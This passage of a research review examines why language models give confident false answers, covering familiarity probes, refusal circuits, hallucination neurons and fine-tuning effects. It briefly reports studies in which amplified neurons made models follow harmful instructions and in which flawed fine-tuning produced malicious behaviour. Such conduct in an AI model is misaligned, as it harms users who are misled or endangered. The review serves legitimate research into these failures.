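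These errors are systematic, and they come before the model can make the comparison correctly. Whether they are overconfident depends on how well the cue behind them predicts the answer. Countries that appear more often tend to be larger (the correlation between log frequency and log size is 0.62), so a model that picks France over Brazil may be making a sensible guess that happens to be wrong. However, because the researchers tested every pair in both orders, position carries no information about the answer, and any strong preference based on it is overconfident.

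This suggests that some overconfident errors can appear before the relevant knowledge does. It is compatible with the biography result, which concerned open-ended completions about unknown people, whereas these questions asked the model to choose between two known entities. The strength of the effect is uncertain because the analysis predicts which entity the model chose, not how much probability it gave that choice.

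### The missing measurement

None of these eight studies tracks a model's confidence about entities absent from its training data through a large pretraining run. Testing the biography result on natural text requires that measurement. The table shows how close each study comes to making it.

| Study | What it measured about wrong answers | What it measured about confidence | Entities known to be absent |
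|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Perplexity of wrong options | Average perplexity only | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Nothing | Probability of the true answer | Yes, until the passages were added |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Whether a known fact was lost | Resistance to a false prompt | No |
| Mohammadzadeh and colleagues | Contradictions, failed matches | Agreement between samples, perplexity | No |
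| Hakimi and colleagues | Nothing | Rank of the true answer | No |
| Elhelo and colleagues | Nothing | Probability of the true answer | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Which wrong entity the model chose | Nothing | No |

One obstacle is finding out which entities the training text doesn't mention. Researchers usually search the text for a name, but a passage may refer to the Buffalo Bills football team as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". A search for the full name misses passages that use only the other names, while a search for every alias also returns passages about the city of Buffalo. When Gottesman and colleagues used another language model to check the results, only 27% of the passages from the broadest search were about the right entity, compared with more than 97% for their labelled index.

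Misclassifying whether a person appears in the training data would distort a study of overconfidence. If researchers wrongly classify a person as absent, the model may answer correctly and confidently from text it was trained on, which makes its confidence about unknown people look more justified than it is. If they wrongly classify a person as present, they will count a wrong answer about someone missing from the data as a failure to recall a known fact.

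Using invented entities avoids the search, and Chang and colleagues' passages show that researchers can create them for large models. Researchers could run the same test on every OLMo checkpoint without further training. It is hard to decide how much confidence in the model's guess is justified, because a realistic invented name may suggest a country and an invented person has no true birthplace to check the guess against.

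Testing models on real people who are missing from the training text would solve that problem, since those people have real birthplaces. The LMEnt models seem well suited to this, because they trained only on Wikipedia and the index records which entities the text mentions. Researchers could choose people documented elsewhere but missing from the index, and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy at each of the 110 checkpoints per pass. These models are small, with at most 1 billion parameters, but the test would show whether overconfidence about unknown people begins at the same time as recall when the training text is natural.

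## How a model separates familiar from unfamiliar names

The biography model's probabilities contained some information about whether a person had appeared in its training data. If large models also carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar, a made-up birthplace reflects both missing knowledge and a failure to use that signal.

A model that can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones may still fabricate. Recognising a name, having the requested fact stored, and answering or abstaining accordingly can each fail separately. A model may recognise James Frida Zhu's name without having stored his birthplace. It may also contain a clear signal that James Frida Okafor's name is new and still answer with a city.

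### Reading and changing a model's activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. Researchers look for signals of familiarity in these vectors, mostly with three techniques.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a name is real, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If the probe works on names it was not trained on, the vector contains information about that property, though the model may not use it.

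A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

vector ≈ constant + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and *a* measures how active it is. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of active features, so most values of *a* are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

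Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the vector while the model runs. If the answer changes, that direction can influence the output. But a large multiple may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself, so a large effect does not always show how the model normally works.

### Base models distinguish real names from invented ones

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested the full range of Pythia base models. The real names came from a collection of Wikipedia facts and belonged to people, companies and products, including the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. Another language model invented similar-sounding replacements. A linear probe then used the vector at the last token of each name to predict whether the name was real.

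The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real name higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so chance is 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters and lower in smaller models. It was highest in layers just before the middle of the network.

Some of the invented names labelled "unknown" had occurred in Pythia's training text. Srinivas and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 names for each relation, half of them invented, against that text. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. The researchers suggest that this may explain why the probe did worst on people and places, where invented names occurred most often. If so, the reported AUC understates how well the probe separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

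The AUC could also overstate how well Pythia separates familiar from unfamiliar names. Names that a language model invents may differ in style from real ones, and a probe could detect that style without any information about what Pythia had read. The researchers reduced this risk by asking for names from similar backgrounds. Training the same probe on a Pythia model with random weights would show how much of the score comes from spelling alone.

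The models made little use of the signal. After "Allan Peiper was born in", a model could write "Victoria" or something vaguer that is harder to get wrong, such as "a region in his country". The two models whose output the researchers examined overwhelmingly gave specific answers, for real and invented names alike. Larger models assigned a higher probability to wrong specific endings than to correct vague ones, while smaller models did the reverse. Web text usually names a place after "was born in", so next-token training should produce a preference for specific answers.

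These comparisons don't show whether the specific wrong answers were spread-out guesses, overconfident errors or both.

### Features for known and unknown entities

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for familiarity features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The researchers asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter base models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. "Known" here means that the model could recall something about the entity, whereas in the Pythia study it meant the entity was real.

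To find a known-entity feature, they calculated

separation score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

and reversed the subtraction to find an unknown-entity feature. They then chose the features whose worst score across the four types of entity was highest. A feature that responded only to basketball players would fail this test. The best features were in the middle layers, which broadly agrees with the probes on Pythia.

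In the smaller model, the chosen known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-entity features were active more often on these, and known-entity features less often.

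Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features affect abstention in the chat version of Gemma 2, whose post-training included examples of declining to answer. They asked the 2-billion-parameter version 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined some of them without any intervention. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown but made up an answer after steering.

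The steering was strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the vectors it was added to. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals dropped sharply. This shows that the chat model normally relies on that direction to refuse. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

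The features also affect recall. In Gemma, as in the biography model, later attention heads retrieve the requested attribute by attending to the name. They attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers steered a known name with the unknown-entity feature, attention to that name fell.

This could help a model avoid overconfident errors. If the model gets less information from the name, its prediction should depend more on the rest of the sentence and move towards the general distribution of cities. The biography model did not fall back on that distribution for held-out people. The Gemma experiments did not measure how the model's probabilities were spread, so they can't show whether the feature has this effect.

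The signal is also much weaker when the model has to report whether it knows an entity. The 2-billion-parameter model leaned towards "yes" when asked if it was sure it knew an entity, even an unknown one, and steering changed its answers only a little.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A model that relies on familiarity alone will make mistakes when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces this failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic.

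This model appears to decline to answer by default. Features for the assistant's role directly activate features for being unable to answer. Features for names in general also activate features for unknown names, so the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless something suppresses the unknown-name features.

If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan suppress the model's default of declining to answer and raise the probability of "basketball". A second pathway, which starts from the word "sport", raises the probability of naming some sport. If the user asks about an invented person, no familiar-name feature suppresses the default, so the model should decline. But if the default failed for some other reason, the pathway from "sport" could still produce a guess, likely with probability spread over several sports.

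The misfire came when the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model could not recall a suitable paper, so it gave a wrong title.

Changing the activity of these features could make the model answer questions it had no answer to, or decline questions it could answer, which is evidence that the features help cause this behavior. But researchers selected these cases because the tracing method worked on them, so they show one way a hallucination can arise but not how common it is. It is also unclear whether the model has any information about its own knowledge beyond a reasonable guess based on how familiar the name is.

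Some models do carry a signal about the answer itself. Ferrando and colleagues searched chat models for features that differed between questions answered correctly and incorrectly, leaving out questions the models declined to answer. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one feature, measured just before the answer began, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A feature like this could help in the Karpathy case, though with an AUC of 0.73 it would miss many errors.

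### Why a signal may not lead to abstention

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between such a signal and the response. They tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions concerned future events or unsolved problems, while others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

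A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The researchers identified 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and calculated

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched the full response 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models had useful information before they produced a word. Yet the margin was positive for between 11% and 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

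To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued training twice from the same point, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. If a part didn't affect the margin, its gate opened in the first run and closed in the second. The remaining parts make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of the heads and layers.

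They labelled each part of the circuit as promoting either commitment (giving an answer) or abstention, then amplified each group up to threefold. The table gives the average results.

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify abstention parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Amplify commitment parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The interventions changed how readily the models answered, but not how well they separated the two kinds of questions. The average of the two error rates stayed at about 31% in all three cases.

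A small classifier that used the circuit's activity raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The original figures imply that the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If so, the classifier would still have allowed answers to about 24.5% of the unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from declining fewer answerable questions.

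Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up in earlier layers and that later layers often correct it too weakly. Two findings support this. First, commitment parts tended to come earlier in the network. Second, extreme amplification of the commitment parts almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but extreme amplification of the abstention parts could not eliminate answers to unanswerable ones.

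Removing the commitment parts changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models more cautious. The definition of these parts may partly explain this result. A part counts as promoting commitment if it adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A part that has no effect on answerable questions and lowers the margin on unanswerable ones would meet this definition, and removing it would cause more unsupported answers. The circuit clearly affects the decision, but the evidence for early commitment followed by late correction is weaker.

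The experiment also didn't test unfamiliar names. "Where was James Frida Okafor born?" has an answer that the model doesn't know, while no one can answer a question about an unknown future. The researchers explicitly excluded wrong answers to answerable questions from their study. Their results bear on how a model acts on a signal, but may not apply to the signal that a name is new.

### Do hallucination neurons come from pretraining?

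*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual neurons, meaning single units in a feed-forward layer, that predict false answers. The researchers asked six instruction-tuned models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements, with a penalty that usually left less than 0.1% of the neurons in use.

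Ten wrong answers could be ten different guesses or the same error ten times, so the neurons may not be specific to overconfident errors.

On new trivia questions, the classifiers correctly labeled 70% to 84% of answers as true or false, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers in five of the six models on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". In the sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 43.1% against 50.6%, although a general signal for unfamiliar entities should have worked there too.

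When Gao and colleagues increased the activity of these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers therefore describe the neurons as encoding over-compliance. If they are right, the neurons have more to do with the decision to answer than with recognizing names.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on two 4-billion-parameter models. The selected neurons again predicted false answers, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.97 across three sets of questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected, so other sets of neurons might have worked about as well.

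Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in one test and 0.9 in another. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation of a causal effect, since switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the drop. However, switching off neurons that cause hallucination should not reduce the number of correct answers. The scoring treated refusals as wrong, so the models may have declined to answer more often, which would fit the over-compliance account, or they may have made more mistakes.

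Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six domains and tested each in all the others. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The domains included moral judgements and finding vulnerabilities in code, where errors are very different from factual errors such as a false birthplace. Classifiers transferred better between the three sets of factual questions that Cavus and colleagues used, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.87. The neurons may therefore carry a signal that is useful for factual questions but doesn't mark every kind of error.

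Gao and colleagues claim that the neurons emerge during pretraining. They applied the classifiers from the instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, and the AUC was above chance for all six models on all three sets of questions. In most models, the weights of these neurons had also changed less than average during post-training.

The base-model results are good evidence that base models already contain information that predicts wrong answers, but weaker evidence that these particular neurons have a special role there. The researchers compared those results only with chance, and random neurons had already beaten chance on trivia in the instruction-tuned models. A stronger test would transfer the random-neuron classifiers as well. Stable weights don't establish a special role either, because a neuron with unchanged weights can still behave differently if its inputs change.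 The causal tests used instruction-tuned models, so they can't show that the neurons produce false answers before post-training. Cavus and colleagues and Vaddi and Vaddi also used only instruction-tuned models, so neither follow-up tested the claim about the neurons' origin.

### What exists before post-training

The table separates what researchers have found in base models from what they have found only after post-training.

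| Signal or mechanism | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a name is familiar | Found in Pythia and Gemma 2 | Found in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Whether an answer is likely to be wrong | Found with classifiers transferred from instruction-tuned models | Found in several open models |
| Control of refusal by familiarity | Not shown | Found in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
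| Declining by default | Not shown | Found in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Commit-abstain circuit | Not tested | Found in ten open models |

Some mechanisms have been found only in post-trained models, but they may have formed earlier, because most researchers didn't look for them in base models. The strongest evidence that pretraining and post-training play different roles comes from Gemma 2, where features that autoencoders learned from the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training probably connected an existing familiarity signal to a new response. Claude's default refusal also supports this, because it depends on features for the assistant's role, which a model learns mainly in post-training.

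The base models in these studies had all finished pretraining, so the results don't show whether the familiarity signal appears before, with or after recall. Researchers could test this directly with Pythia's saved checkpoints by training the name probe and measuring recall and confidence at each one. If the signal came first, models would already contain the information needed to avoid overconfident errors about unknown people when those errors begin.

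## Further training that raises or lowers hallucination

If a kind of training causes false answers, changing that training should change how many the model gives. Experiments that make such changes can also show whether training erased or only suppressed a fact the model no longer recalls, and whether a model that stops giving a false answer has learned the true one or only learned to decline.

### Learning new people

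Zucchet and colleagues took their standard model, which had learned 64,000 invented people, and fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Its recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps. It learned very little about the new people in that time, though it did learn them with much longer fine-tuning. Recall of the original people suffered more when there were more new people to learn.

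The researchers then mixed biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a technique called replay. This helped the model recover some of what it had lost, but did not prevent the initial collapse.

They blame part of the difficulty on overconfidence, because the model starts with confident wrong answers about the new people and needs many steps to correct them. Suppose it gives Lagos a probability of 0.9 for James Frida Okafor, but the correct city in the fine-tuning text is Cairo. Cross-entropy training pushes down the score of each wrong city in proportion to its probability, so it pushes Lagos down with a strength of 0.9. If the model had spread its guesses evenly over 800 cities, the push on each wrong city would have been only 1/800. If the model picked Lagos because known people with similar names come from there, correcting the mistake could also weaken true facts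 about those people. The experiment does not isolate the effect of overconfidence, which would require a comparison with a model that recalls just as much but is calibrated about unknown people.

Fine-tuning barely changed the model's attention weights, including those from the attribute to the name, so disrupted attention during recall probably doesn't explain the forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues also trained a much simpler network, with one layer of 256 hidden neurons and no attention, to match 8,192 random keys to values. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it showed the same rapid forgetting, slow learning and partial benefit from replay. Changes in a feed-forward memory are therefore enough to produce the effect, though they may not be the only cause in the language model.

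After the collapse, the model still got some of the original people's attributes right, even though its attribute loss on them had risen close to the no-knowledge baseline. In related runs that trained on one group of people after another, recall of earlier groups sometimes improved again after the first drop, without any replay, so the facts must still have been partly stored. But after many changes of group, the model lost them completely.

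Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen worked much better. For this test, the researchers trained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom were each eight times as likely to appear as any of the others.

On average, each of the 120,000 rarer people appeared about 11 times in training, and each of the common ones about 89 times. The model recalled the common people correctly but got only about 50% of the rarer people's attributes right. Fine-tuning on the rarer people raised that accuracy to nearly 70%, with no sudden collapse. The model always names some value, so it gave the same number of answers about them as before, but the share that were wrong fell from about 50% to just over 30%. For people already in the training data, more exposure can replace false answers with true ones.

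### Unknown facts in question-answering data

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar problem with real facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they fine-tuned a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family on questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and highly known if the model's top answer was right with every set.

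The training sets were all the same size but contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the known ones. When test accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they now reduced accuracy. When half the facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8%.

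The model also got worse at answering questions about facts it had clearly known. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relation with a linear regression:

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

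Learning unknown facts equal to 10% of the training set is therefore associated with a fall in accuracy of about 0.8 percentage points. The regression alone can't separate the effect of unknown facts from the effect of long training, because the model learns those facts late. The runs without unknown facts separate the two better, because their accuracy hardly fell even after 50 passes.

Accuracy also fell on types of question missing from the fine-tuning data. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it less accurate about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

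### Guessing from the relation

Fine-tuning on a fact can cause harm even if the fact isn't new to the model. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared fine-tuning on popular and unpopular facts. In their most controlled test, every training answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and only the popularity of the subjects differed. For example, one model learned that Chrysler is in the USA, and another learned the same about Robinson, which is far less well known. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that only repeated the training answers would fail.

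The model fine-tuned on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for the one fine-tuned on unpopular subjects. The original model scored 20.1%, so even the unpopular examples helped, probably by teaching the format. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular test subjects, and the gap grew as the test included less popular ones. This rules out the explanation that each kind of training data helps most with similar test questions.

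Ghosal and colleagues propose that a model can answer a question about someone's occupation in two ways. It can use what it has stored about the name, or ignore the name and guess a common occupation. If the stored information is weak, guessing reduces the training loss more easily, so fine-tuning shifts attention from the name to the words that ask about occupation. Those words appear in every question about occupation, so the shift also affects answers about well-known people.

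They proved this for a transformer with one layer. They define a fact's salience as how strongly the name alone points to the right answer, and show that the model can give a wrong answer when

attention to the name ≤ *d* / salience

where *d* is a constant. If one fact has four times the salience of another, attention to the name has to fall four times as far before the model gets it wrong. In this proof the weights that store the fact do not change at all. The model hides the fact, and restoring attention to the name would bring it back.

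In Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, attention to the subject was lower after fine-tuning on unpopular facts. Training on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as training on the most popular half, which suggests that a moderate number of popular facts can offset the effect of the unpopular ones.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested a similar idea with invented people. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model about some of these people through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes. When all the questions about one attribute were about people the model had never encountered, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Accuracy fell less when some of the questions about that attribute were about known people, even with the same number of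 unknown facts.

Accuracy and attention to the person's name fell together. When the researchers added a small number of known facts late in training, attention recovered and the errors became much less common. The test facts were never in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have relearned them, which means at least some had been suppressed rather than erased.

### Interference between similar names

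These findings seem to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, in which attention barely changed. The format may explain the difference. Their fine-tuning data described new people in biographies of the same form as before, whereas the other models had to learn how to respond to questions and could learn to neglect the name in the process.

A follow-up by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, helps to separate the possible causes. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known well before fine-tuning. They then repeated the training while allowing only some of the weights to change. The table gives accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

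| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention weights were changed, the model learned the question format and lost little of its old knowledge, but it learned almost no new facts. Changing only the feed-forward layers caused nearly all of the damage to old knowledge. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' account and suggests that learning to attend less to the name is not the main cause here. Reduced attention to the name could still contribute, because the feed-forward layers affect the inputs from which later layers compute attention.

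Kaplan and colleagues also tried to keep both the old facts and the new ones, using self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy of it, and then trained on all the facts with the loss

total loss = next-token loss + difference from the frozen copy's predictions

where the second term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by only about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with about 15 under ordinary fine-tuning, and ended at about 91%. The model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well, with final accuracies between 78% and 84%.

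Self-distillation also improved accuracy with Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses. The model's accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before fine-tuning, 79.5% after normal fine-tuning, and 85.2% after self-distillation. The study did not count abstentions, so the remaining 14.8% may include refusals as well as false answers. But the model did not improve just by answering less, since it gave more correct answers.

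To find out why new facts damage old ones, Kaplan and colleagues varied the names of the new entities. Some were invented but realistic, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". With realistic names, forgetting grew sharply as the researchers added facts. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could start to give wrong answers about Milan. There was almost no forgetting with random identifiers, even after a million new facts.

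This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, because the identifiers should have used up capacity too. It is weaker evidence against the view that the model learns a general habit of guessing. Random identifiers look nothing like real names, so a model could learn to guess about identifiers and still answer normally about cities.

The result also fits the idea that overlapping names cause the biography model's overconfident errors, since the same overlap would let training on Okafor's true attributes change the model's answers about Zhu.

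### Models that learn their own false statements

All the training answers in those experiments were true, but in reinforcement learning a model trains on text it wrote itself, which can contain falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) examined what happens when that training rewards only the final answer in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. A model asked to name the highest mountain might write in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract this, and then answer correctly. The reward makes the model more likely to produce the whole text, including the claim about Arizona.

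The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. The Qwen models had 4 to 30 billion total parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and QuALITY, a set based on articles and stories that were first given to the models in extra pretraining. Each training set had 3,609 questions. Another language model picked out false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. For comparison, the researchers collected false statements that the models made about questions they had never been trained on.

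They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the model's own falsehood among the options, and tested the model at the start of reinforcement learning and at eight later checkpoints. They then calculated

memorisation score = average rate of choosing the falsehood after it appeared in training − rate just before

The average score was 4.83 percentage points for falsehoods in rewarded text and 0.17 for the comparison set. The effect appeared in all six models, with scores between 3.19 and 6.88. The probability of the false statement given the question also rose sharply after the relevant update, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format.

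Retracting a false statement gave almost no protection. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods never differed by more than 0.18 points.

The effect was stronger for harder questions, and the training method suggests why. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the method scales each reward by how unusual it is within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

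If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6. If seven are correct, each gets about 0.4. A false statement in a lone correct attempt therefore receives about seven times as much reinforcement as a false statement in one of seven correct attempts.

When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", the models chose the new option 7.23 percentage points less often after a falsehood had been reinforced. The researchers counted "None of the above" as correct, which implies that the other options were all false. The main test therefore measured how often a model chose its own falsehood over other falsehoods. A higher score doesn't mean that the model would now give that falsehood in place of a true answer it has learned.

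Another limitation is that the comparison statements came from different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding a particular falsehood from the effect of training on the question in general. Falsehoods from unsuccessful attempts at the same questions would make a better comparison.

The models still chose the falsehoods about as often after a second pass through the data. A penalty for moving away from the initial model reduced the average score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points. Post-training can thus make particular false statements more likely, and ordinary further training does not reliably remove them. Some false answers may be much more likely in a finished chatbot because of post-training, even if the model could already produce them before it.

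*Emergent Misalignment* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) also reports hallucination early in training, but during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on medical and mathematical data that was flawed to varying degrees. On the medical data, hallucination scores rose sharply near the start, about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour appeared. On the mathematical data, they rose without any malicious behaviour. The order seen on the medical data may help developers monitor fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence about whether hallucination begins with recall, because the model had learned its facts long before fine-tuning.

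### Do common falsehoods crowd out rare truths?

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to correct false answers by directly lowering their probability. They argue that a model trained on uneven data gives common answers to questions about rare subjects. If the text mentions red shoes from one brand a thousand times as often as blue shoes from another, the model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. Their explanation is close to Ghosal and colleagues' account of guessing from the relation, but they place the problem in pretraining.

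Their method first asks the model for its most likely answers to each type of question. It then pairs the correct answer to each question with five wrong ones drawn from the 20 most frequent. Training combines two losses:

total loss = preference loss + λ × next-token loss

The preference loss trains the model to raise the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one, and the next-token loss trains it to raise that probability in absolute terms. The table shows PopQA accuracy for two base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

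| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Preference loss only | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| Both, with wrong answers chosen by popularity | 24.8% | 35.5% |
| Both, with wrong answers the model tends to give | 37.7% | 48.6% |

Training the model to make wrong answers less likely helped only when it also learned the right ones, and only when the wrong answers were ones it tended to give. Using wrong answers chosen for their popularity gave worse results than using none. Likely falsehoods therefore do seem to compete with the correct answer and hold it back, but the table gives less support to the claim that they are likely because they are popular in the data.

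The paper doesn't report abstentions. The best 4-billion-parameter model didn't correctly answer 62.3% of the questions, down from 87.0%. Most of these failures were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions, because the prompt included an instruction to give short answers and no examples of declining.

A larger problem is that the models seem to have been trained on the questions used to test them. The evaluation set has 12,518 questions, and the paper describes repeating about 13,000 questions three times to make 38,000 training examples. It describes no separate test set. The gains show that the method teaches specific facts efficiently, but not that it reduces false answers to questions outside the training data.

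Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models already had latent memories of many correct answers. In their example, the question was what Yungay is the capital of, and the correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th among the model's answers with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. This is weak evidence of memory, since a model could build that answer from the question alone.

Despite its name, PretrainRL starts from models that have finished pretraining. The researchers chose base models because they expected post-trained ones to resist new facts. The difference was modest: the 4-billion-parameter base model gained 24.6 percentage points on PopQA, and its instruction-tuned version gained 22.5. The experiment suggests that training can replace some established false answers with true ones, but it doesn't test whether training can stop false answers from forming.

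### Training to abstain

Developers cannot teach a model every fact, so they also train models to say "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the half-known, half-unknown dataset, replacing the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those. The table shows the share of all questions in each category, calculated from these two figures.

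| Training answers for unknown facts | Stopping point | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | After 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early stopping point, abstention training cut wrong answers by 34.6 percentage points and correct answers by 6.7. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43% to 61.8%. Abstaining at random would have left it at 43%, so the model had learned to decline mainly when it would have been wrong. It still answered more than a fifth of all questions incorrectly.

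The new labels also made long training less harmful. Between the two stopping points, the share of correct answers fell by 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 points when the model was trained on the true answers to unknown questions.

Liu and colleagues object that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its hallucinations. This is partly right, because the model has not learned the missing facts and might still give a false answer if a user insists on one. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether this happens, or measure how the remaining probability was spread over possible answers. But when the model abstains, the user does not receive a false statement.

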